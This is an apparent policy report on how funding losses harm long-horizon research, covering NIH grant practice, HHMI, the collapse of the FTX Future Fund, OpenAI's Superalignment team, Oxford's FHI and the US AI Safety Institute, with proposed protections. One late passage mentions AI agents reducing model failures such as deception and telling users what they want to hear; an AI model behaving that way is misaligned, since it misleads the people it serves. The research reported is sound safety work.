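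The total number of grants is a poor measure of the harm. It fell from about 64,000 in 2024 to just under 58,500 in 2025 and 56,600 in 2026. These totals count each year's payment on a continuing grant, so a five-year grant normally appears five times, but only once if it is prepaid. Some of the decline therefore reflects fewer payments for the same amount of research, and the number of new and renewed grants is a better measure.

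Prepayment might also prepare the way for budget cuts, according to scientists and politicians who spoke to Roll Call (*Budget maneuvers expected to reduce NIH funding opportunities*, 2025). Once an agency has paid for its existing grants in full, a government can shrink the next budget without visibly stopping anyone's work. A funder that prepays its current researchers to protect them from a cut may therefore make that cut more likely.

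### What longer and more tolerant funding achieves

An endowment prepays a programme's costs indefinitely, but it is by far the most expensive way to protect a programme. If trustees spend 4% of the fund each year, a programme that costs £1 million a year needs a £25 million endowment.

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity that became rich when it sold Hughes Aircraft in 1985, is one of the largest endowed funders of research. No legislature votes on its budget, but its leaders can still change their minds. In February 2025 they ended a $60 million programme to make university science teaching more inclusive.

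*Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, used the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's (HHMI) support for scientists to study whether longer and more forgiving funding leads to better research. In the 1990s HHMI appointed scientists for five years at a time and let them change direction. Its first review was fairly lenient, and those who lost their appointment got money for a further period while they wound down their work. NIH's standard grants were usually shorter, paid for a particular project and ended more abruptly.

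Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. HHMI picks people who are already doing exceptionally well, so the economists chose a comparison group of 393 scientists who had won prestigious awards early in their careers and mostly relied on NIH. They gave more weight to those whose records most resembled the HHMI group's before its appointment, then compared how the two groups' output changed.

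"Incentives and Creativity" estimated that a Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number among the most cited 1% by 96%. The HHMI scientists also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that attracted fewer citations than their own least-cited earlier work. These failures make the result more convincing, because scientists taking bigger risks would produce more flops as well as more hits. There would be little reason to expect more flops if HHMI had simply chosen people who were about to do better anyway.

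The study cannot show which part of the arrangement produced the results. HHMI scientists had more time and freedom, but also more money, detailed advice from leading scientists and a famous name on their applications for other grants. HHMI's judges may also have noticed promise that did not appear in publication records, in which case the estimates are too high. The 73 were among the best biologists in the country, so giving the same freedom to an average laboratory might achieve much less.

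HHMI reviewed its scientists every five years and dropped some of them; it promised no one permanent funding. The results are therefore evidence for long funding periods, a lenient first review and money to wind down after funding ends, and they are compatible with a funder's right to stop.

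## AI safety work that lost its funding or backing

Few AI safety researchers have funding terms as generous as those HHMI gave its biologists. Some work on in-house teams at companies or in governments. Most of the others depend on philanthropic grants, and a single philanthropy provides more than half of that money. Since 2022, a charitable fund, a company team, a university institute and a government institute have each lost their funding or backing.

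### Who pays in late 2026

Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest donor. It mainly spends the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The figures below are estimates for AI safety alone:

| Philanthropy | Gave in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Average grant in 2025 | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1,000m | $1.8m | Moskovitz and Tuna |
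| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m | Not published | Donors it advises |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250m | – | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30m | $100m | Not published | Its founders and its investments |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m | $390,000 | Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of Skype |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | $370,000 | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
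| Five smaller funders | about $20m | about $40m | Varies | Various |

Coefficient's share is roughly 72% in 2025 and 56% in 2026. It is falling even though Coefficient's own giving has more than doubled, because other funders' giving is growing faster. The totals are rough because the 2026 column consists largely of plans, some money that passes through two funders is counted twice, and the 2025 figure for Coefficient covers only the grants it made public.

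Britain is the most visible government funder, through its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and pays for outside research. The 2025 Spending Review gave the institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, and on 24 October 2026 the government promised another £120 million (AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). The institute's American counterpart gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). That puts the British budget at around £60 million a year, so the new money equals about two years' spending, though AFP doesn't say what period it covers.

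The Alignment Project is the UK AI Security Institute's main fund for outside research. Its first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million (the institute's *The Alignment Project*). Its backers include other governments, philanthropies and several AI companies. An earlier, smaller scheme offered up to £200,000 per project from a £5 million fund (DSIT's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*).

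Grant lengths are much harder to find than grant sizes. The institute's overview of the Alignment Project gives none, and none of the large philanthropies seems to publish a typical length. As a rough guess, if a researcher costs £100,000 a year in salary and overheads, the average Alignment Project grant of about £450,000 pays a team of three for 18 months, and the largest grant pays the same team for a little over three years. Neither is long for a programme in mathematical assurance. The institute also thinks it is unlikely to run a similar scheme in 2026, though it plans other academic grants, so a team whose first grant is running out may have to find a different funder.

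AI companies employ many safety researchers and give them daily access to unreleased models, which no grant can fully match. The companies publish very little about what these teams cost. Some also pay for outside work. OpenAI's Mia Glaese said that supporting the Alignment Project complements the company's internal research, and that no organisation will solve the hardest problems alone (Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*).

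For many grantees, the most immediate risk is probably a slow renewal. Coefficient has the money to make more grants than its staff can assess, so even a group it rates highly can wait for its next one. It also closed an open call for proposals so that its staff could spend more time recruiting founders for projects it thinks are missing. That is a reasonable use of scarce staff, but researchers who had planned to apply lost the chance without anyone having assessed their research.

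### Donors who own similar shares

In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, Wallsten (2026) argues that a single funding source is a single point of failure, even when the funder means well. One of his examples is CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that relies heavily on funding from Coefficient. More donors would reduce this risk, but only if their fortunes do not all fall at the same time.

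Donations from the main funders of AI safety work might well fall together, because several of those funders are linked to investments in AI companies. When the AI developer Anthropic announced its first funding round in May 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor, alongside others including Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic Ventures). The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly its stake in OpenAI. Funders linked to these investments account for nearly four-fifths of the giving expected in 2026.

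This shows how many donors have had some stake in AI companies, but not how much of their money depends on one. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook (whose parent company, Meta, is a large AI developer), and any of the investors may have sold or given away shares since 2021. None of them publishes a full list of holdings. Their common exposure is documented, but the claim that a fall in AI shares would sharply cut safety funding is still a guess, except for the OpenAI Foundation, where it is close to certain.

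Donors' exposure to AI shares may be useful when they fund short projects. AI shares ought to rise when AI advances quickly, so these donors would have the most to give when safety research was most urgent, and a slump might mean that the danger had receded too. But a ten-year programme has to pay salaries even during a slump, and share prices can fall because of a price war or a scandal while the technology keeps improving.

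### The FTX Future Fund

The Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried and other leaders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It aimed to give away at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly up to $1 billion. By September it had committed about $160 million to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other causes. This made it a serious second source of money for AI safety, which had previously had only one large donor.

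On 10 November, when FTX's customers could not withdraw their deposits, the fund's staff resigned together. They wrote that they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably fail to honour many it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud for taking customers' money.

Much of the money had never been the donors' to give, so FTX's customers had a stronger claim to it than the grantees did, even after the fund had paid out the grants. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several projects, agreed to return about $27 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical work that needs many years, decided to return a $1.25 million grant because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors.

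Paying grants in advance would not have helped much, because a bankruptcy court can pursue money that has already reached the grantee. Good investments would not have helped either. FTX had put $500 million into Anthropic, but its bankruptcy estate sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to help repay creditors.

After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy invited grantees who had lost their FTX funding to apply to it. It also paused most new commitments in the same areas for a time and raised its standard for grants, because the field now had less money. The collapse therefore made funding harder to get even for people who had never dealt with FTX, much as a general cut in biomedical research does more harm than a funding gap at one laboratory.

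Little is known about what happened to the grantees. Some found other funding and some presumably dropped their projects, but nobody seems to have counted them. A count is still possible because archived copies of the fund's public grant list survive.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to find out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, led the team. Both resigned in May 2024, and the team ended that month, ten months after it began.

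The promise was weaker than it sounded because OpenAI had offered a fifth of the computing power it had secured "to date", an amount that would not grow with the company. If OpenAI's total computing power tripled every year, that amount would be less than 7% of the total after one year and about 2% after two. The announcement also set no yearly amounts, so even an insider with the full figures could have argued in May 2024 that most of the promised computing power was still to come.

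*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported, however, that people close to the team said OpenAI had never delivered it. According to Quartz's summary of Kahn's reporting, leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for the chips that AI models run on, and its allocation never came near 20%. These sources were anonymous, and no records of the allocation are public. But Leike gave a compatible account under his own name. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities for quite some time (Popular Science, *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*). He also said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024).

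Goldman (2024) relayed the news that the team was to dissolve. OpenAI told Bloomberg that integrating the group more deeply into its other research would help it meet its safety goals. Sam Altman, the chief executive, publicly replied to Leike that he was right and that the company had a lot more to do. A good argument for the reorganisation is that safety researchers who work beside the people building a model can influence it earlier. But a separate team with its own allocation is easier to check on, and once the team had gone, outsiders had even less chance of finding out what became of the 20%.

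Office politics may have mattered as much as priorities. Sutskever voted with other board members to remove Altman in November 2023, but Altman returned within days. After that, Sutskever was probably a weak sponsor for the team, whatever anyone at OpenAI thought of its research.

Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks to lead similar work, and Sutskever founded a company. Fortune named eight more safety researchers who had left OpenAI by August, including co-founder John Schulman, who also went to Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April, estimated that the number of people working on the long-term risks of very capable AI at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to about 16.

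Much of the work also survived. The team had already published its best-known result, on whether a weaker model can usefully supervise a stronger one, together with the code. In June 2024 OpenAI published a study of the inner workings of GPT-4, with Sutskever and Leike among its authors. The people who left could not take unpublished results, OpenAI's unreleased models or their claim on its computing power. Outsiders cannot tell how much this delayed them, since Anthropic had its own models and chips.

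### Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study the largest risks to humanity, including those from AI. Wallsten calls it arguably the most influential AI governance group in the world. Its yearly funding, mostly from philanthropists, grew from about £1 million to several million pounds. Oxford closed it on 16 April 2024, although it still had donors.

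The institute said it had faced growing "administrative headwinds" in the Faculty of Philosophy, its home within the university. The faculty stopped it from raising money or hiring in 2020, and in late 2023 decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Oxford said it had decided to close the institute after one of its regular reviews of how it organises research, and that researchers elsewhere in the university would probably continue work in the field.

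Wallsten's explanation is that a centre with outside money and a higher profile than its host department did not fit rules designed for managing faculty and degree courses. This is plausible and fits the dates, but he is an outsider and cites no account from the faculty. Other commentators have pointed to an offensive email about race that Bostrom wrote in the 1990s and apologised for in January 2023. That may have made the institute harder to defend, but the freeze began more than two years before the apology.

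Oxford has not explained in any detail what was wrong with the arrangement, but it was entitled to end it. A university that had to house any centre a donor would pay for would lose control of its own research. It would also take on administrative work and risks to its reputation that the donors' money did not cover.

The closure was slow enough for people to leave in stages, and for the staff to organise what amounted to a partial planned shutdown. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside the institute, had become an independent charity in 2021. Toby Ord, a senior researcher, joined another AI group at Oxford. Anders Sandberg, who had been there for most of the institute's existence, wrote a long final report on what it had done and what others could learn from it. The institute's publications are still available.

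The hiring freeze probably did more damage than the closure. For almost four years no newcomers could join and learn from existing staff, and whole research groups left. Former members say the institute took unusual questions seriously before anyone else did. They may be right, but there is no measure of this, and some of them now work on those questions at better-funded organisations.

### The US AI Safety Institute

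The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to test advanced models and develop standards for them. Unlike the other three, it has kept its budget, receiving $10 million in each budget year from 2024 to 2026 (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*).

The US AI Safety Institute first appeared to be at risk in February 2025, when its director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced that she was leaving (Fortune (2025)). Soon afterwards Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people and that the institute was "gutted". Two weeks later Axios (2025) confirmed 73 dismissals across NIST, 42 of them in offices that dealt with the semiconductor industry and none of them technical staff. The institute survived these cuts.

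In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. His reason, given in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, was that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It would also assess foreign AI systems and resist burdensome regulation abroad.

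Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Chris MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, wrote that the core mission continued under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness. Wallsten went furthest, writing that the government "dismantled and repurposed" the institute.

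"Repurposed" is a fair description of CAISI, but "dismantled" is hard to reconcile with its later record. In July 2026 the centre was still testing advanced models and doing research, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, and Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, was still its head of AI safety. A government loan had raised its funding for the year to about $15 million. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient, the field's largest donor, so some of the reporting on the field depends on that donor too.

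The centre has lost much of its standing, however. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns, one of the researchers who left OpenAI in 2024, had since worked at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to that company. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of AI models. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)).

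The centre now has a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and in early November it still had no permanent director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials have been asked to report informally to the White House. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior people to the White House. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Critics fear that political appointees will soften or bury findings that the industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

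An elected government is entitled to change what its own institute works on, and the new mission has defenders. City Journal's *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026) argues that the centre has the right focus but too little capacity. The House science committee unanimously backed a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for it, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the committee that the centre could use more resources. The decision to stop publishing is harder to defend this way, because it makes the tests less useful to everyone outside the government, whatever the tests are for.

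Long-horizon research probably lost little. The centre's listed tasks are mostly testing and standards. Wallsten complains that national safety institutes concentrate on testing because it is measurable, and he makes no exception for the original American one.

### How these losses compare with older ones

The postdocs and students who left American jobs after an NIH grant came late mostly stopped publishing. OpenAI's safety researchers, however, had a competitor eager to hire them, just as NASA was eager to hire the Arrow's engineers. In AI safety, the more likely loss is of people moving from public and independent work to companies. Kratsios told Congress that the people who can test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector. A government that lets such people go may not be able to afford to rehire them. The Future Fund's individual grantees were probably more like the biomedical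 postdocs, because many were early in their careers and had no employer to move them to another project.

There is no documented case in AI safety of a technique being lost the way the method for making Fogbank was. The field is young, most of its researchers still work in it, and much of what they have done is recorded in papers and code.

| Case | What the record shows | What people assert or nobody has measured |
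|---|---|---|
| Future Fund | The staff resigned, promised grants went unpaid and some charities returned money | How many people left the field, and which projects never happened |
| Superalignment | The team dissolved, and its leaders and other safety researchers left | The size of the computing shortfall, and any delay to the research |
| Future of Humanity Institute | It closed, and the staff's contracts ended | Why Oxford closed it, and the value of the environment it lost |
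| US AI Safety Institute | Its name and tasks changed, directors came and went, and it stopped publishing assessments | Whether politics has altered its findings, and how much expertise it has lost |

No study seems to have followed the people in these cases the way Tham and colleagues followed laboratory staff through tax records. The evidence consists of official statements, news reports and the recollections of people who were often unhappy with the outcome. The losses may be larger than they look, because the better-known researchers are easy to trace, while someone who gave up after losing a small grant in 2022 has left almost no public record.

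Coefficient's renewal queue would allow a fairer test. Some of its grantees must have received their next grant on time while similar ones waited, and Coefficient could compare what the two groups' staff did afterwards. Sample size was a problem even in the much larger biomedical study, and a study of a few hundred AI safety researchers could probably detect only a much larger effect.

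## Protections proposed for long-horizon AI safety research

The most detailed plan for protecting long-term research on AI came in March 2026, when Wallsten, the president of the Technology Policy Institute, an American think tank, proposed an institute that no university, government or donor could close. The failures that prompted the plan include Oxford's closure of the Future of Humanity Institute and the renaming of the US AI Safety Institute. Some other protections are already in use. The rest exist only in other fields, and nobody seems to have worked out how they would apply to AI safety.

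| Protection | Where the idea comes from | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Endowed institute | Proposed for AI governance research | A donor who loses interest or dislikes the findings |
| Institute founded by law | Proposed for AI safety in Britain and the US | A minister who closes or repurposes it |
| Several funders | Already in use in AI safety | One funder leaving |
| Multi-year computing pledge | Already promised for AI safety | A shortage of chips |
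| Exit grant with notice | Borrowed from philanthropy in other fields | A sudden stop |
| Shared bridge reserve | Borrowed from biomedical research | A late renewal, or a funder's collapse |

### An institute with its own endowment

Wallsten proposes that the companies building the most advanced AI pay about $250 million into a trust, with no board seats, no veto and no right to take the money back. Trustees would serve staggered terms, so nobody could easily replace the whole board at once. The trust would fund an institute away from Washington and Brussels, which would spend about $12 million a year on 14 permanent scholars, 20 to 30 visitors and a small staff.

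The legal part has a precedent in the irrevocable trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. Meta put $280 million into the trust and cannot reclaim the money.

Spending 5% of a $250 million endowment each year gives $12.5 million, only just above the planned budget. At a more cautious 4%, a $12 million budget needs $300 million. The founders of the Santa Fe Institute, an independent research centre in New Mexico that Wallsten takes as a model, also hoped for $300 million. Forty years later it spends $9 to $11 million a year and has run repeated deficits. Wallsten therefore budgets $800,000 a year for contingencies and a reserve, and accepts that the proposed institute might have to rely partly on grants and membership fees. A $50 million endowment would cover only about a fifth of its costs.

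An endowment also preserves the founders' influence. Whoever picks the first trustees and writes the research mandate could shape the institute for decades, as Wallsten acknowledges.

Wallsten's institute would study governance, including how companies and countries compete over AI and how anyone could verify an agreement between them. It would not need access to companies' models, and its budget includes only $300,000 a year for computing and data. He leaves technical safety work to companies' own teams, government institutes and engineering bodies.

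The reasoning applies fairly well to mathematical assurance and the theory of training, at least where the work needs mostly people and modest computing. It applies poorly to experiments on the most advanced models, which get more expensive as models grow while an endowment's income stays roughly level. A company that had given up all control of the money could still refuse access to its models, and Wallsten thinks that depending on such access pulls an institution towards consensus. An endowed technical team could instead study models that anyone can download, but these are weaker.

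### Writing an institute into law

In 2023 the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, proposed a national laboratory provisionally called Sentinel. It would test advanced AI, develop ways to control it and support approaches that companies were neglecting, such as algorithms that are easier to interpret. The institute wanted the laboratory to have the legal freedoms Parliament had given ARIA, a technical expert in charge, and enough money to work at the frontier. It cited the roughly £1 billion a year that the AI company DeepMind had been spending as an indication of scale. The institute argued that funding nothing would be better than funding a laboratory too small to matter.

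Britain set up its AI Safety Institute later that year, inside a government department and without its own act of Parliament. Now called the AI Security Institute, it has about 100 staff, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* in The Indian Express. A parliamentary committee has since called for an AI Safety and Security Bill, partly because the institute still depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, according to *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* from the Society for Computers and Law. But the committee wants the legal powers to go to a separate regulator rather than the institute.

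The Tony Blair Institute had wanted research and regulation in one body because it saw regulating AI as an unsolved research problem. The committee's arrangement, which separates the two, may be safer for long-horizon work, since a regulator with an urgent case always has a reason to borrow the researchers. But the new law might protect only the regulator and leave staff at the separate research institute as exposed as they are now.

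In the United States, a bill backed by the House science committee would write the former US AI Safety Institute into law. Its sponsor, Republican Representative Jay Obernolte, wants continuity and thinks it is unhealthy for each new administration to "spin up a brand-new agency", according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. The bill would provide $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

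Obernolte thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million a year. FedScoop reported that he proposed that figure in committee, then withdrew it because nobody could yet say what the centre would need. An earlier draft would have authorised $100 million a year for only three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That comes to $300 million over three years, compared with $120 million over six.

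The most important detail for long-horizon technical research is an amendment, listed in the House Science Committee's record of the vote, that adds work on explainability and interpretability. It would give researchers who study how models work a legal basis for their work there. However, listing a duty does not reserve money for it, and managers usually put duties with deadlines first.

A statute would stop a Commerce Secretary from closing the centre unilaterally, but Congress would still have to approve its funding each year. A separate House bill (text on the legislation tracker Bill Sponsor) would establish the centre only "subject to the availability of appropriations". A statute also would not necessarily have prevented this year's changes of director or the decision to stop publishing assessments.

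Newer bills would give the centre more to do. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that one discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, would let the centre limit how quickly companies increase their models' capabilities. A centre with that power would be hard to abolish, but its staff would have less time for research that might produce results in 2032.

None of these bills is law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the package's science committee bills had reached the House floor, although Obernolte thought a combined bill might be ready for a vote in December. Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January must start again in the next one.

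### Several funders, and computing as well as cash

FAR.AI, a non-profit that does technical safety research, received more than $30 million in funding commitments in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five main supporters: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, CSET, and the AI Safety Fund, which an industry body supports. FAR.AI expects this mix of funders to help it offer long-term jobs and withstand changes in funding.

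The five supporters are less independent than they look. CSET depends on Coefficient. The AI Safety Fund began in 2023 with money from AI companies and several philanthropists, including Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn, who also fund Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, respectively. A research group can judge how secure its funding is by tracing its grants back to the original donors.

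Having several funders does not reduce the average loss, even if they make decisions independently. If each funder has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year, a team with one funder has a 20% chance of losing its whole budget. With four equal, independent funders, that chance falls to about one in 600, but the chance of losing at least one funder rises to 59%. The expected loss is a fifth of the budget in both cases. Four funders therefore suit a team that can shrink by a quarter and keep working, but help much less if one experiment needs the whole team.

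Having several funders does not make the grants longer either. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a jointly funded call, offers up to $1 million per project, but for only one or two years. The Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* allows multi-year projects and may pay for longer ones in instalments. However, its grants typically range from $10,000 to a little over $300,000, so the largest might pay one researcher for a year or two.

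Universities can rarely afford the chips needed for experiments on large models. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised British researchers $50 million of computing a year for five years. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* lists Imperial College London and projects led by Oxford and University College London among the recipients. The researchers will get access through British cloud companies, mainly to study the safety of AI agents.

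Because the pledge is in dollars, it should buy more computing each year, unlike the fixed amount of computing that OpenAI promised its Superalignment team. If prices fall by 30% a year, the last $50 million will buy about four times as much as the first. But the pledge does not pay salaries, so a laboratory that lost its main grant could have computing time but no staff to use it.

The pledge also depends on one company. Jensen Huang, the chief executive who announced it, resigned on 12 November during a scandal and was reinstated 11 days later, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). There is no sign that Nvidia reconsidered the pledge in the meantime. Nvidia could make the pledge firmer by paying the cloud companies in advance.

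### Exit grants and a shared reserve

An exit grant is a final payment that gives a grantee time to look for other money after a funder decides to leave. Coefficient, the largest funder in AI safety, made one to Future of Research, a group that tries to improve how science is organised. Coefficient had given the group $300,000 over two years, but then did less work on science policy than it had planned and felt unable to judge the group properly. The final grant was $150,000, or one more year at the old rate, according to the explanation reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Future of Research*. Coefficient does not seem to have promised exit grants to its AI safety grantees.

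Health foundations have thought about this for longer. Grantmakers In Health, an American association of health funders, has publicised a seven-element framework for leaving a field responsibly. It warns that a badly managed exit can leave the field worse off than before the funders arrived.

In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, stopped funding a handful of areas that made up less than 5% of its annual giving. Coefficient apologised to the affected grantees for the surprise. A similar decision about AI safety would be far more serious because other donors could not quickly replace Coefficient. This is a good reason for a dominant funder to give longer notice than a small one.

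A notice period protects a research programme only if the funder can still pay during it. When FTX collapsed, the Future Fund could not have honoured one. A reserve held by a third party would still have been available, provided the money in it had not come from FTX.

Universities offer bridge funding to their own laboratories, but many AI safety groups have no university behind them. Several philanthropies could instead pay into one reserve shared by many groups. Suppose 20 teams each cost $3 million a year. If each team kept its own six-month reserve, the total would be $30 million. A shared reserve of $7.5 million could cover five teams at once for six months. If each team has a one-in-ten chance of a funding gap in any year, and the gaps are unrelated, more than five teams would need the reserve in only about one year in 90.

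A shared reserve is vulnerable because it relies on the teams' funding gaps being unrelated. If all 20 teams depended on the same donor and that donor left, the reserve would last about six weeks.

The closest existing arrangement to a bridging scheme is probably Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund. It pools donations, holds the money in advance and can act within days, according to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. It made six grants in 2025, but it chooses grants for their effect on catastrophic risks, so it is not a bridging scheme itself. Such a scheme would also need a rule about who qualifies. The easiest rule would be to cover only teams whose work another funder has recently reviewed and wants to continue.

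### A ten-person project that loses its funder

An invented project makes the costs easier to compare. Ten people work on a five-year problem for $3 million a year, or $300,000 each. Their only funder decides to leave at the end of year two, when the project has spent $6 million and needs another $9 million. Finding a new funder takes nine months. Inflation is ignored.

| Protection | Cost | If a new funder arrives after nine months | If none arrives |
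|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | The team has already dispersed | Two years of work |
| One year's notice | $3 million, only if the funder leaves | The whole team continues without a break | Three years of work |
| Six-month reserve | $1.5 million, set aside at the start | The whole team has a three-month gap, or six people stay throughout | Two and a half years of work |
| Endowment | $75 million at 4% a year, or $60 million at 5% | The team does not need a new funder | All five years, and income afterwards |

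With the six-month reserve, the team would still go three months without funding. That is about as long as the typical gap in the study of late NIH grants, so some people would probably leave. The team would probably do better to choose six people early and pay them for the full nine months. That would cost $1.35 million and leave $150,000 for the others to hand over their work.

An endowment needs $75 million, which could pay for five such projects from start to finish. It makes sense for an institution that expects to move from one long problem to the next. A funder that wants to be sure of finishing this project could set aside the whole $15 million at the start.

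Whether notice is worth $3 million depends on the cost of replacing the team. Suppose rebuilding it later would cost an extra $6 million. Ignoring the value of the third year's research, notice is worth its cost if it has at least an even chance of preventing a rebuild that somebody would otherwise pay for. The reserve needs only a one-in-four chance, but it is more likely to run out before help arrives.

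These results depend on the assumption that the search takes nine months. If it took five, the reserve would be enough and cost half as much. If it took 18, neither the reserve nor the notice would keep the whole team together. The timing of the research also matters. If the project's main experiment ends in year three, a year's notice saves the result even if no new funder appears.

### Whether AI is moving too fast

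The main objection to all these protections is that nobody should make a five-year commitment in a field that may change beyond recognition within two years. AI systems might be able to do the remaining research better and more cheaply than people could. The results might also come too late to influence the systems they were meant for.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the forecasting group AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow development. The group puts the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. If these forecasts are right, AI will be better than human researchers at the work for most of a five-year project that starts in January 2027.

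A panel that the Forecasting Research Institute polled in April and May 2026 gave much later dates. The panel forecast when AI would beat strong professionals in every occupation that is mainly not physical. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median dates of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records), assuming that it happens this century. If either date is right, the project would finish at least 15 years before AI reached the milestone.

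The two forecasts concern slightly different milestones, since replacing AI researchers is a narrower achievement than outperforming good professionals in every office job. This explains only part of the gap, because the AI Futures Project also expects very broad abilities soon. The panel also answered before the rapid progress of this summer and autumn, which is a reason to give its dates less weight. Funders will have to make decisions before the forecasters agree.

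A funder that is unsure how fast AI will progress can choose a promise that does reasonably well either way. Suppose there is an even chance that AI makes the last three years of the ten-person project pointless. A funder that has irrevocably prepaid everything could waste $9 million, or $4.5 million on average, while one that has promised a year's notice could waste $3 million, or $1.5 million on average. Fast progress is therefore a strong argument against irrevocable funding for a single project, but a much weaker one against promising notice.

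AI systems already do some of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. In small open models, the agents reduced ten failures, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. A funder should probably not commit today to paying people for five years of similar work.

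Researchers could already measure all ten failures, so the agents could try a method, see the score and try again. Much long-horizon work has not reached that stage. In mathematical assurance, for instance, people still have to decide what "safe" should mean for a power grid before anyone can prove that a controller is safe. AI may soon help with that too, but the experiment is not evidence that it can. In the ten-person project, AI is more likely to take over parts of the work in year three, so that the team needs fewer people or can attempt a harder problem.

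Short grants also do badly when a field has to move quickly. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it, The Indian Express reported. A team that first had to apply for money and hire people could not have done that. The Foresight Institute, which is quick for a grant-maker, aims to decide on applications within eight weeks of a deadline, and FAR.AI expected to take about a year to double its research staff even with the money in hand. The AI Security Institute's work was a test rather than long-horizon research, so it is better evidence for long funding of a trained team than for a fixed five-year plan.

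Wallsten argues that rapid progress makes his institute more urgent, because the ability to evaluate and adapt stays useful after specific rules go out of date. That may be true, but the institute would take four or five years to reach full size. If it opened in 2027 and the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, the period it was meant to study would be largely over before it had all its scholars.

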